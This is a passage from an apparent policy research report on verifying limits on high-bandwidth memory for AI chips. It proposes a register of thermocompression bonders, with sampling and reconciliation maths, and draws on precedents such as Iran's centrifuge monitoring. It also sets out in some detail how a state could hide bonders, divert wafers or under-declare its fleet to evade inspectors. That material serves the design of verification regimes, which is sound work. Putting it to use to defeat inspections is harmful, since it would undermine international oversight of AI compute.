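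Cost is probably why wafers run out before bonders do. At Hanmi's price of 3 billion won per bonder, Samsung's whole fleet would cost about 1.3 trillion won, using the highest estimate of its size. According to Lee, Samsung plans to spend 60 trillion won on P5, its next memory plant at Pyeongtaek, though P5 won't make only HBM. A company that has paid for the wafers would be foolish to leave them waiting for a few more bonders, so it buys extra bonders.

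Wafers also take time to become memory. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a DRAM wafer to a finished accelerator, and it treats published capacity as the rate a plant reaches at the end of the year. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese memory to a quarter of the unadjusted figure. By the same reasoning, Samsung's capacity of 250,000 wafers a month in December 2026 will affect accelerators sold in 2027, so the row for 170,000 is the better guide to 2026. Samsung's expected shipments are about half of the ceiling in that row, and bad dies, failed stacks and wafers still in the plant would account for the difference.

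A wafer limit is harder to verify than a bonder limit. The tools that set it also do other work, so an inspector can't easily tell how many wafers they could process if they did nothing else. Samsung also reportedly plans to increase its HBM wafers by 47% in one year, so last year's wafer limit is a poor guide to next year's. For a state with a large DRAM industry, the safest wafer ceiling would have to include ordinary DRAM lines that the state could convert to HBM.

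For HBM4, inspectors can also count base dies, since every stack needs exactly one, whatever its height and however fast the bonders run. According to ZDNet Korea, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes SK hynix's HBM4 base dies, and Samsung makes its own in its foundry business. If a memory maker buys base dies from an outside foundry, the foundry's shipment records would give an upper limit on its stack output, and the memory maker doesn't control those records.

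Each of these limits holds separately, so the inspector should calculate as many as the evidence allows and use the lowest. In some places, that could become the bonder limit. Hsiao reports that Hanmi warns of a bonder shortage from 2027. If that happens, some memory makers will have finished wafers but too few machines to stack them. A state whose suppliers refuse to sell it bonders could reach that point sooner.

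## Setting up and checking a register of bonders

Every ceiling on output so far has used a fleet size estimated from press reports and revenue, and those estimates range from 450 to 1,150 machines for the three big memory makers. A register would replace that range with a list of individual bonders, each with an owner and an address. No public list of this kind exists, but several researchers have proposed registers for other chipmaking machines, and governments have tried something similar with centrifuge parts, disc factories and pill presses.

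### What the verification proposals cover

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches an agreement modelled on nuclear inspections. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip to an international organisation, and would do the same for the machines that make the chips. Baker then considers how a state could cheat. If a state under-reported what its declared machines produce, inspectors could catch it by fitting instruments to the machines, tracking the factory's purchases of materials and keeping a permanent watch on its exits. A state could also put undeclared machines in a declared factory, so inspectors would look for secret rooms by comparing the building with its plans. Finally, a state could build a secret factory, which inspectors would have to find through satellites, suppliers' sales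 records and visits to suspect sites. Baker stresses that he is showing what nuclear methods could do and isn't recommending this particular system.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come closest to the reasoning behind a bonder ceiling. They suggest that inspectors could bound how many chips a factory can make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want key firms in the chip supply chain to register their production facilities with a central verifier and document each transfer of components, while inspectors audit factory inventories. They single out extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for tracking. Tracking these would tell an inspector little about Chinese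 memory, because CXMT makes its DRAM without them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals and finds that the proposals give more attention to chips already under monitoring than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chipmaking equipment alongside the chips would help if the computing power needed for a violation falls, because secret factories would then become easier to build. They don't analyze legal and commercial objections, which may be the harder part of setting up a bonder register.

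None of these passages mentions thermocompression bonders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a draft list of equipment to register that includes hybrid bonding machines and, as a separate item, "Equipment for producing High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM)". A thermocompression bonder fits the second item, but so do the etchers and plating tools that make TSVs. Anyone setting up a bonder register would have to write their own definition.

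### Which machines go on the list

Since a list of product names would miss machines that owners can upgrade to thermocompression, the register needs a definition by capability. It could cover any machine that

- places single dies on a wafer, a substrate or another die,
- places them to within 3 micrometres, and
- presses each die with a head hot enough to melt solder.

The 3-micrometre limit is a suggestion. Kulicke & Soffa's machines were already placing dies to within 1.5 micrometres in 2016, so the limit leaves some room for a producer who accepts less accurate placement. The definition deliberately includes bonders at Intel and the packaging companies, because their owners could convert some of them to memory. The register would record each machine's use, and the inspector would decide separately whether to count it.

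The definition has to name hybrid bonders explicitly because they don't melt solder. They belong on the list because every layer they place frees a thermocompression bonder for another stack. Upgradeable flip-chip machines could go on a secondary list that wouldn't count toward the ceiling until the maker reports selling an upgrade kit. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that such a list needs regular updating, and Hanmi brings out a new model nearly every year, so an annual review seems about right.

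The register also needs a rule about parts. A factory that buys enough spare bond heads, stages and controllers could assemble a bonder that no maker ever shipped, or turn a two-head machine into a four-head one where the design allows it. Numbering each bond head would cover both cases, but would require two to four entries for each machine.

### Entering the machines and following them

1. **Declare the existing fleet.** On a fixed date, every owner lists its bonders by maker, model, serial number, number of heads, plant and present use. Broken, stored and borrowed machines go on the list too. On the same date, the makers hand over their shipment records, going back at least to 2017, when Hanmi launched its first dual bonder for stacked memory.
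2. **Mark each machine.** Inspectors compare the serial number on the frame with the one in the machine's controller. They then fix a numbered plate to the frame with a seal that breaks if anyone moves it.
3. **Report sales from both ends.** The maker reports each machine when it leaves the factory, and the buyer reports it on arrival. Neither sees the other's report. Distributors report as well.
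4. **Reconcile the two sets of reports**, machine by machine.
5. **Record moves and scrapping.** An owner gives notice before moving a bonder. An inspector or a sealed camera watches the destruction of any machine that an owner wants to strike off.
6. **Inspect a sample** of the machines on the list, at short notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses seals with unique numbers to show whether anyone has opened a container. The seal in step 2 shows less. A working bonder has to stay open, so its seal can only show that the plate hasn't moved to another machine. On a bonder in storage, inspectors could also seal the power connection, and a broken seal would mean that someone had used the machine. Baker puts the number of seals the IAEA verified around 2020 at 25,000 a year, which is over twenty times the upper estimate of the number of bonders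 in the three memory makers' fleets.

A recent smuggling case shows why inspectors can't rely on labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server company Super Micro. According to the prosecutors, the real servers had gone to China, and the accused showed inspectors dummies carrying the makers' labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check their hosts' credentials, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works, which for a bonder means watching it place dies.

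Without step 5, a plant could explain any missing machine by saying that it left last week. For AI chips, Baker proposes a minimum stay, which requires a site to keep each chip for a set period after receiving it. Bonders normally stay in place for years, so a three-month minimum would hardly inconvenience an honest owner. Baker also suggests a compulsory storage period before destruction as an alternative to observing the destruction. That would work less well for bonders, because old machines remain useful for making shorter stacks.

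### Reconciling the two sets of reports

The balance for one state over a year is

machines at year end = machines at the start + arrivals − departures − machines scrapped.

Suppose a state starts the year with 400 registered bonders, and owners send 5 abroad and scrap 8. Makers report shipping 60 machines to the state, but buyers report receiving only 57. Two of the missing three are in transit. The third is a demonstration machine, which the buyer left out because the maker still owns it. Counting the demonstration machine, the state has 400 + 58 − 5 − 8 = 445 bonders. The two in transit will appear in the next report.

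A register suits bonders better than AI chips. Most bonders go straight from the maker to the factory that uses them, usually with the maker's engineers present. Avellar and Grunewald describe chips passing from the designer through server builders, a few large distributors and many scattered resellers, and they doubt that anyone could follow every transaction. Some buyers already have an equivalent duty under US export rules, which require certain approved data centre operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

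Matching reports prove little when the buyer and seller have the same interests. SEMES sells to its parent, Samsung, so one corporate group would file both reports. Hanmi's sales to SK hynix never cross a border, so customs offices cannot supply a third record. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks alone as effective only against unsophisticated cheats, but a government could cheat in more sophisticated ways. Inspectors in South Korea, which has the largest known fleet of HBM bonders and the largest maker of the machines, would need their own evidence of what leaves the bonder factories.

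### How many machines to inspect

Suppose a state declares 400 bonders and 20 of them aren't where the register puts them. An inspector picks 40 entries at random and goes to look. The chance that all 40 machines are there is

380/400 × 379/399 × … × 341/361 ≈ 0.115,

so the inspector finds at least one gap with a probability of about 88%. Baker gives a simpler formula that treats each pick as independent:

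machines to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the chance of detection the inspector wants, M is the number of missing machines, and N is the number on the register. For p = 90%, the formula gives 45 machines and the exact method gives 43, so the formula is slightly conservative.

The probability falls quickly when fewer machines are missing. The last column uses the earlier figure of 730,000 stacks a year for a bonder that places 1,000 dies an hour without stopping.

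| Missing, out of 400 | Chance that a check of 40 finds one | Checks needed for 90% | Stacks a year the missing machines could make, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 43 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 66% | 82 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 147 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 19% | 274 | 1.5 |

The parties therefore have to decide how much hidden memory matters before anyone can choose a sample size. If they settle on 1.5 million stacks, enough for more than 180,000 accelerators at eight stacks each, the inspector must check over two-thirds of the fleet. It is then easier to check all 400 bonders, since they probably stand in a dozen or so buildings and reading one more plate takes minutes once the inspector is inside. By contrast, Baker estimates that verifying a cap on AI training could mean examining between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, which makes sampling unavoidable.

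Sampling is more useful for the slow checks, such as timing a machine or comparing its log with the plant's wafers. Inspectors have to draw the sample at random from the whole register. If the 400 machines stand in ten plants of 40 and all 20 gaps are at one plant, an inspector who checks every machine at one randomly chosen plant has only a 10% chance of finding any of the gaps.

The visits should also be close together, or the owner could truck the same bonders from plant to plant ahead of the inspector. Good seals make this harder, as do live video checks in which the inspector directs the camera, has staff hold up a code and asks to see particular serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate video checks below a visit, partly because a state could fake the video with AI.

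Sampling from the register cannot reveal a machine that was never on it. The calculation assumes that the 400 entries are the whole fleet. If a state has another 50 bonders in an undeclared building, the inspector can check all 400, find every one in place, and still not know about the other 50. Baker recounts that the IAEA's older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In three of the four countries where the agency later investigated secret facilities, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

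### Makers' service records

Bonders need a lot of maintenance, and their makers do much of it. The makers' service records are therefore a source of information on the fleet that is independent of the owners. The entry for each visit gives the date, plant and serial number. If a maker's engineers worked on 412 different machines in a state that declared 400, the inspector has at least twelve serial numbers to ask about.

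During a dispute in spring 2025, Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK hynix's plants, which showed how much a memory maker can depend on their visits. SemiAnalysis thought SK hynix would within months have had trouble shipping its main products. If that was right, nobody could run a large hidden fleet of current Hanmi machines for long without Hanmi's help or a very good substitute.

The judgement was never fully tested. SK hynix signed another contract with Hanmi in May, and no published account reports how much its output suffered in between. SemiAnalysis was also writing about the most demanding products, made to NVIDIA's standards. A state planning to hide bonders could train its own technicians and stock up on parts beforehand, and it could tolerate more breakdowns than SK hynix would. So a service visit to an unregistered machine is strong evidence of a violation, but clean service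 records are only mildly reassuring.

Parts sales extend the check to owners who do their own repairs. Suppose bonders of one model use an average of four replacement heaters a year, and the maker sends 1,800 heaters in a year to a state with 400 registered machines. That is enough for 450 machines. The extra 200 heaters might be in a storeroom, which an inspector can visit. The figure of four is invented because makers don't publish wear rates, but they must know the true figure to plan their own stocks. The method would be weaker if owners used third-party parts or stocked up before the register began.

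An agreement could also forbid makers to service or supply any bonder without a registered number. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose loss of access to regulated components as a penalty for undeclared transfers. A ban on servicing would have a similar effect, but nobody would first have to prove a violation, because the owner of a hidden machine would lose the maker's support from the start.

The same files would improve the ceiling, because they should record the speed each machine reached in its acceptance test, its running hours and any conversion kits the maker's engineers fitted. SEMES's records are again the weakest, because SEMES and the owner of its machines belong to the same group.

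### Earlier registers of production machines

The closest precedent for a bonder register is the monitoring of Iran's centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, because inspectors tracked both the centrifuge parts and the machines that made them. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It agreed to report changes and let inspectors count and number the parts for twenty years. It also declared the machines that form the rotors, and the agency monitored those machines continuously.

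The system worked while Iran cooperated. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped giving the IAEA the monitoring data in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022. The IAEA has since reported that it has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and can't restore it. After inspectors left, a bonder register would go out of date more slowly in a state that imports its machines, because the foreign makers would still record what they ship there. A state that builds its own bonders would be in Iran's position, and its register would become less reliable every month.

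**Optical discs in Hong Kong.** In the 1990s, factories in Hong Kong pressed pirated CDs in very large numbers. Under a 1998 ordinance, a disc factory needs a licence from the customs department, may work only at the licensed premises and must mark its discs with a code that identifies the factory. Importing or exporting replication equipment also requires a licence. Customs officers could therefore treat an unlicensed production line as an offence without having to prove that any particular disc was pirated.

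Customs officials and the music industry, who had reason to call the law a success, reported that the large pirate lines mostly disappeared from Hong Kong. Some production moved to other parts of Asia, where several governments passed similar laws over the next few years. Pirates also turned to recordable discs, which anyone could copy on a computer drive that needed no licence. For bonders, the equivalent of the computer drive would be a placement machine that falls just outside the register's definition.

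**Pill presses in the United States.** Federal law requires sellers and importers of tablet presses and capsule-filling machines to identify their buyers, keep records and report transactions to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The reports give investigators leads on people who make counterfeit pills. They are not a register of owners, because buyers file no matching report and no inspector checks whether a press is still where the seller sent it.

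In January 2024, eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had ignored these rules while thousands of presses and capsule machines were sold on its site. eBay denied wrongdoing. The DEA seized nearly 80 million fake pills containing fentanyl in 2023, though many came from Mexico, where the American rules don't apply. Pill presses are cheap and come from many sellers, while HBM bonders cost around $2 million each and come from about half a dozen companies, so reports from the bonder makers would be far more complete. Even so, the pill-press rules show that reporting achieves little when it covers only one side of the sale and nobody checks the machines.

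### Secrecy, and who holds the register

A full register would be valuable to the companies in it. SK hynix would learn how fast Samsung is expanding, and Hanmi would learn exactly what its customers had bought from ASMPT and Hanwha. The 2025 dispute began over a rival's order, so suppliers clearly care about what their customers buy elsewhere. Service files are even more sensitive, since they can show how fast a line runs and how often it fails.

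To calculate a ceiling, inspectors need only the number of machines and heads in each state and the fastest rate of each model. They also need enough detail to find any machine they choose to check. Wasil and colleagues suggest a general principle of limited access, under which inspectors see only what they need to rule out a violation. The register's holder could publish only national totals and let each maker and owner see only its own entries.

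A company could keep even the detailed list to itself until an inspection. It would give the inspectors its total and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that no longer matches if anyone alters the list. When the inspectors drew an entry, the company would reveal it and prove that it was on the original list. Inspectors couldn't reconcile the hidden entries with the makers' reports, so this arrangement suits locations and present uses better than serial numbers.

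The proposals differ on who should run such a system. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an international body modelled on the IAEA or on the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China on a governing council, with a technical body to coordinate verification, and would also support each country's own efforts to check on the other. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about American export controls, expect private auditors to do much of the work because the responsible bureau is short of money and staff. No accreditation scheme for such auditors exists yet.

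A bonder register depends most on nobody being able to edit both the shipment reports and the receipts. The maker's government could hold the reports and the buyer's government the receipts, with an international office comparing them. That works for Micron's plants in Taiwan and for Chinese factories that buy from abroad. It fails for South Korea, where Hanmi, SEMES and Hanwha sell to SK hynix and Samsung, because one government would hold both records. It would also fail for China to the extent that Chinese factories use Chinese bonders. In these cases the international office would have to monitor the bonder factories themselves. Baker suggests cameras and exit monitoring for highly centralised suppliers. The workload would be light, since Hanmi's newest plant would have shipped little more than one bonder a day even if it had reached its planned output of 420 a year.

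## How much memory unregistered bonders could make

An inspector who finds every declared bonder in place must still allow for undeclared ones. The number a state could hide depends partly on how easily it can move them and what kind of building they need.

### Moving a bonder

The Datacon 8800 TC advanced is 1.88 metres tall on a base of 1.6 by 1.2 metres, according to Besi. Kulicke & Soffa's wafer model takes up 2.75 by 1.86 metres. Neither listing includes a weight, but similar machines weigh about two tonnes. Semiconductor Directory lists an ASMPT bonder with a heated head at 2,100 kilograms (*Nova Plus*) and a flip-chip machine accurate to 2 micrometres at 2,200 (*FDB350*). Twenty machines of that weight would total about 44 tonnes, or two heavy lorry loads, though bulky crates might need a third or fourth lorry.

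A thermocompression bonder weighs a little over two tonnes, so it can be moved with a forklift and an ordinary lorry. An EUV lithography machine weighs roughly 180 tonnes, travels in some forty freight containers, and takes the maker's engineers months to assemble. An AI accelerator on its circuit board weighs a few kilograms and needs only a server to plug into, and a person could carry a suitcase of them through an airport.

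Bonders can also run in a modest building. CAE Online's *Used TORAY FC 3000WS #9236573 for sale* lists a Toray thermocompression bonder, built in 2013, that runs in a class 10,000 clean room and draws up to 19.1 kilovolt-amperes. Many pharmaceutical plants also meet that clean-room standard. The floor has to bear about 1.5 tonnes per square metre, which is too much for most offices but not for a concrete ground floor. Twenty bonders would draw less than 400 kilovolt-amperes, excluding the clean room's fans and cooling. They would cover 40 to 100 square metres, depending on the model, so the line might fill a few hundred square metres with space for loading and repairs. Besi also offers a version of its bonder for much cleaner rooms. A memory maker would probably want that version, because a particle trapped between thin dies can ruin a stack.

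Moving a bonder between two prepared rooms and restarting it might take one to three weeks, most of it spent on test stacks, but that is a guess. Besi's model calibrates itself, and technicians can carry its temperature sensor from one machine to the next. A hidden line could skip the months of qualification because it has no commercial customers to satisfy.

### The second-hand market

The Toray machine of 2013 has already sold, and CAE Online's *Used TORAY FC 3000L2 #293672227 for sale* advertises another from 2015. Bonders can stay useful for much longer. GCE Market's *KARL SUSS FC150 (UBA+SRA) Flip Chip Bonder For Sale* describes a flip-chip bonder built in 1996. Its maker refurbished it in 2004, its owner packed it for shipping in 2010, and it was sold as being in good working order. It had done development work and small production runs, so it is weak evidence of how long a bonder lasts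 on an HBM line.

Sellers of used equipment often have no reason to know where it goes next. Infineon's *Hanmi CAM Press (T&F)*, a 2026 listing for a used Hanmi packaging press in Germany, makes the buyer responsible for disconnecting, packing and shipping it. If an owner sold a bonder on the same terms, the register's entry for it would be out of date unless the owner had to report the sale.

Kaur, writing for Reuters, relayed a Financial Times report that Samsung and SK hynix, the largest HBM makers, had stopped selling used chipmaking equipment for fear of breaching American export controls and sanctions on Russia. Mobile World Live adds that the newspaper's sources were three equipment traders, who said the companies had been storing machines in warehouses since 2022. Neither account mentions bonders. If the warehouses contain any, the register's rule on stored machines would cover them.

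Some research laboratories also own capable machines. Tohoku University in Japan has a Toray FC3000W, and C2MI's *Toray FlipChip Bonder* describes the same model at a Canadian research centre, where it can stack dies on 300-millimetre wafers. One laboratory machine couldn't make much memory, but a register limited to memory and packaging companies would leave out all such machines.

### What twenty hidden machines could make

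Twenty bonders at Hanmi's price of 3 billion won would cost about 60 billion won, or roughly $40 million. The table uses the formula and rates from the 100-bonder example and assumes 12-high stacks and eight stacks per accelerator. The wafer column assumes 417 good dies per DRAM wafer.

| Assumption for 20 bonders | Stacks a year, millions | Accelerators a year, millions | DRAM wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
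| Average output of SK hynix's and Samsung's machines | 2.5–6.0 | 0.3–0.7 | 6,000–14,000 |
| 500 to 1,000 placements an hour, 75% uptime, 99% yield per bond | 4.9–9.7 | 0.6–1.2 | 13,000–26,000 |
| 1,000 an hour, no stoppages, no losses | 14.6 | 1.8 | 35,000 |
| 4,000 an hour, no stoppages, no losses | 58.4 | 7.3 | 140,000 |

Even at the lowest rate in the table, the bonders would cost about $130 for each accelerator they supplied with memory in their first year, which is too little to deter a government.

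The 4,000 in the last row is from Besi's brochure, which lists 1,000 placements an hour for the 8800 TC advanced when it dips each die in flux and 4,000 when it doesn't. At 4,000 an hour, each of the two heads has 1.8 seconds per die. Besi's head heats at 200°C a second and cools at 100°C a second, so in that time it could do little more than set the die down. Still, 4,000 is higher than Kulicke & Soffa's "sprint" rate of 3,500, and an inspector calculating a ceiling for a fleet that includes the Besi model should use the 4,000 figure.

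Real machines will be slower than their data sheets indicate. Spirox's *Flip Chip Bonder (CoW)*, a distributor's page, lists a cycle time of 2 seconds a chip for one of Toray's bonders. According to a footnote, this excludes searching, bonding and releasing the vacuum, which are the steps that take longest in a film process.

### What else the line needs

The bonders would need a steady supply of DRAM dies, nearly all with TSVs. Twenty bonders, each placing 1,000 dies an hour, would use 26,000 wafers a month, about 15% of Samsung's HBM wafer output at the start of 2026. A state could hardly build a DRAM plant of that size in secret, so it would have to divert wafers from a plant that inspectors already know about. Under one forecast, China will start 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month in 2030, and the diversion would take less than 2% of them.

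The diverted wafers would have to come from lines that can make TSVs. Patel and colleagues call the tools for this step the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, so a state with many DRAM lines but few TSV tools would have trouble supplying hidden bonders. Because bonders need dies to stack, inspectors who verify the TSV wafers also limit what undeclared bonders can make.

The plant that makes the wafers can also bump, thin and cut them, then send the dies to a second site. Huawei's suppliers already divide the work this way. A hidden second site would need the bonders, base wafers, a moulding press, a grinder, a saw, some testers and, for batch reflow, an oven. Packaging companies own most of this equipment for other products, so none of it would stand out on a purchase list.

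The traffic would be light too. Wafers usually travel in boxes of 25, so 26,000 a month is about 35 boxes a day. The line would produce 9.7 million finished stacks a year, or about 27,000 a day, and without their trays a day's stacks would fill a three-litre jug.

Skilled people may be harder to hide than the machines. When Hanmi recalled its support staff from SK hynix in 2025, about 60 engineers left, according to TrendForce. SK hynix had ordered about 150 Hanmi bonders between mid-2023 and then, so there were about two engineers for every five machines, or eight for a line of twenty. That may overstate the need, because Hanmi also supplies SK hynix with more than ten other kinds of equipment. A government could find eight engineers, but they would have to learn to bond 30-micrometre dies without the maker's help.

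### Machines from before the register

A state that expects a register can buy bonders before the register starts. Besi quotes a lead time of 8 to 10 weeks, and SK hynix's January 2026 contract with Hanmi allowed about eleven, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Places 9.7 Billion Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi Semiconductor*. Negotiations on an agreement would last far longer than that. Twenty extra machines would not strain the suppliers, since one Hanmi factory can assemble and test about 50 at a time, as Evertiq's *Hanmi opens new plant to boost output of dual TC bonders* reports. Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had already built up a large stock of tools in case export controls tightened.

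A state could hide the most bonders in its opening declaration. Press and revenue figures put the number of HBM bonders in South Korea between 350 and 850. If the country had 850 but declared 350, nobody could use those figures to show that it had left out 500, which could make enough memory for 15 to 30 million accelerators a year at the rates in the example. Inspectors can only resolve this uncertainty by matching the bonders' serial numbers to the makers' shipment records.

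Records that start in 2017 would miss older machines such as Toray's 2013 model, which takes 6 seconds a die, or at most 600 placements an hour, and accepts dies as thin as 50 micrometres. SK hynix's 8-high HBM3 used dies of about that thickness, judging by the company's statement that its 12-high dies were 40% thinner. Twenty such machines, running three-quarters of the time at 99% yield per bond, could make 9 million 8-high stacks a year, enough for 1.1 million accelerators. If the 6 seconds exclude bonding time, as Toray's 2-second figure for the later model does, the total could easily be half that. An inspector shouldn't exclude a machine because of its age, and the makers' lists should go back as far as their files do.

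Some HBM needs no new bonding. Patel and colleagues described a trade in which companies ship HBM into China inside simple chip packages, and buyers there melt the solder and remove the stacks. A count of bonders would miss this memory, so it would have to be found through import records.

### Ordinary flip-chip machines and an oven

In batch reflow the oven makes the joints, so the placement machine might not need a fast-heating head. Yamaha Motor's *High-Speed & High-Accuracy Flip Chip Bonder YSB55w Specifications, External dimension* lists 13,000 placements an hour, accurate to 5 micrometres. Besi's fastest flip-chip model makes more than 9,000 an hour at the same accuracy. Two of the Yamaha machines could place more dies than twenty bonders that each place 1,000 an hour.

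An error of 5 micrometres is an eighth of the spacing between connections in current HBM. Molten solder pulls a slightly misplaced die back towards its pads, so an error of this size might be tolerable. Warping is the bigger obstacle, because nothing holds the die flat in the oven. Warping probably rules out this method for 12-high stacks, and perhaps for 8-high ones.

This route would most likely produce four-high stacks, since their dies can be thicker and stiffer. Eight of these stacks with 24-gigabit dies would give an accelerator 96 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of NVIDIA's H100, and would need only 32 placements. At 75% uptime and without losses, two Yamaha machines could place enough dies for 5 million such accelerators a year. This assumes that the machines could handle HBM dies at their rated speed and that the state could supply 34,000 DRAM wafers a month.

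The register's definition requires placement to within 3 micrometres and a head hot enough to melt solder, which would exclude the Yamaha machine. Besi's 8800 CHAMEO is borderline because it places dies to within 3 micrometres of their neighbours but only to within 5 across a whole panel, and buyers can add a head that stays at one temperature. Loosening the definition to include every such machine would also bring in many ordinary packaging lines. It seems better to limit short stacks by counting TSV wafers, and to treat a flip-chip machine at a memory plant as a bonder unless its owner can show what it makes.

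### Hybrid bonding

A production line that used only hybrid bonding would need no thermocompression bonders. Memory companies have discussed hybrid bonding for years but kept postponing it. Hanmi launched a hybrid bonder for HBM in 2020. TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) reported that the major HBM makers were considering hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4 and had confirmed plans to use it for 20-high HBM5. By August 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, talk of introducing it had shifted from HBM4 to the next version, HBM4E. In 2026 ASMPT described its thermocompression bonders as proven for 16-layer stacks, which removes one reason to switch early.

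Kim reported in April 2026 that mass production was expected in 2029 or 2030, for stacks of 20 or more layers. Hanmi planned to show a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder by the end of 2026 and to open a hybrid bonder factory in the first half of 2027.

Looser height limits would push that date back. Hybrid bonding saves height by removing the gap that solder bumps need between dies, and this matters less if stacks can be taller. At 775 micrometres, a 16-high stack has about 48 micrometres for each DRAM layer, including its share of the base die. A 20-high stack of the same height would have 39, a fifth less. ZDNet Korea says JEDEC is considering raising the limit to 900 micrometres. A 20-high stack would then have 45 micrometres per layer, only 7% less than today's 16-high stack, and solder might still fit. The industry's view that the change could delay hybrid bonding by five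 years is therefore plausible. But taller stacks would need a taller processor beside them, and Patel and colleagues point out that current equipment can't accept thicker processor wafers.

Before about 2029, a state would gain little from hiding hybrid bonders. Patel and colleagues describe good yields as extremely difficult even for two layers, so a secret line would waste most of its dies. After that, inspectors will have to count hybrid bonders as carefully as thermocompression bonders and add their placements to the total. Chipmakers already use hybrid bonders for processors, so many will be in place before memory makers need them.

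### How many missing machines a register has to notice

The parties to an agreement would first choose how many hidden accelerators they could tolerate. The table gives the smallest number of bonders that could make enough memory for that many, assuming each accelerator uses eight 12-high stacks.

| Hidden accelerators a year | Bonders at 1,000 an hour, 75% uptime, 99% yield | Bonders at the average output of SK hynix's and Samsung's machines |
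|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 3–7 |
| 500,000 | 9 | 14–33 |
| 1 million | 17 | 27–66 |

To detect 150,000, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026, the parties would have to notice as few as three bonders missing from the register.

Matching makers' reports with buyers' would reveal even one missing machine, but only among new machines from independent foreign makers.

Bonder counts estimated from revenue are far too coarse, because uncertainty about the average price alone left a 61-machine range in the estimate of Hanmi's sales over nine months.

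Parts sales would reveal hidden bonders somewhat better. If each of the 400 registered machines needed four replacement heaters a year (an invented figure), the declared fleet would use about 1,600. If heaters fail at random, that total would typically vary by about 40 either way (the square root of 1,600). Twenty hidden bonders would use another 80, and an inspector who raised the alarm at 80 above the expected figure would catch them only about half the time. Over three years, the extra use would reach 240 against a typical variation of about 70, which is hard to miss. Three hidden bonders would add only 36 heaters in three years, too few to distinguish from random variation.

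A balance of TSV wafers couldn't detect three unregistered bonders at a large producer either, because ordinary changes in yield could hide the wafers they used. At 1,000 placements an hour each, they would use about 4,000 wafers a month, under 2% of the 250,000 a month that Samsung expects to reach by the end of 2026.

The inspector can avoid much of the problem by counting deliveries instead of declarations:

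machines in the ceiling = all machines delivered − machines proved scrapped or sent abroad.

If the makers' lists show 430 bonders delivered to a state, and the owners declare 400 and prove that 10 were scrapped, the inspector counts 420. The ceiling therefore already includes the 20 unexplained machines, wherever they are. It doesn't include machines on no maker's list, such as bonders the state built itself, bought second-hand from a country without a register, or acquired before the records began. The inspector has to add an allowance for these. An allowance of 20 machines would be reasonable for a state with 400 bonders and no bonder industry, and would raise the ceiling by only about 5%.

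A state with a large declared fleet may not need hidden machines. If bonders place 1,000 dies an hour when running, SK hynix's and Samsung's fleets ran for 17% to 41% of the year. At that level of use, 400 declared bonders would have idle capacity equal to the full-time output of 236 to 332 machines, so their owners could exceed an output limit simply by running them longer. Hiding another 20 would be worthwhile only if inspectors checked the running hours of the declared ones.

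## A trial on China's reported memory output

China is the hardest case for the method. Published estimates of its HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of about six, and nobody has published the number of bonders in the country. An analyst can still estimate how many bonders would be needed to process the wafers that Chinese companies are thought to devote to HBM, then compare that number with press reports of machines in China to see whether a shortage of bonders could be limiting output.

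### How much HBM China makes

Most outside estimates are based on SemiAnalysis's. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, June 2026) puts CXMT's HBM capacity at about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, out of a total of roughly 265,000. It forecasts 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI bases its forecast of Huawei's accelerators on these figures and adds 10% for XMC.

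These figures are modelled. CXMT's prospectus for its share listing doesn't mention HBM, and about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, which fits the low starting figure. The later figures assume that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM than it would choose to. Ordinary DRAM currently earns CXMT better margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer.

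In February 2026, AI Frontiers projected that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million "dies" that year, mostly for HBM3. "Dies" must be a mistake for "stacks", because the article says the 7 million would supply about 600,000 AI chips, with eight stacks per chip and 70% of the packaged chips working. That matches a calculation using stacks, since 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 is 612,500. Seven million dies would make only 875,000 8-high stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips.

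Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators in 2026. Each uses four stacks, for a total of 960,000. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, so the two companies together would make about 1.2 million stacks, plus any that Huawei's packaging partners spoil.

| Estimate for 2026 | Published | Stacks, millions |
|---|---|---|
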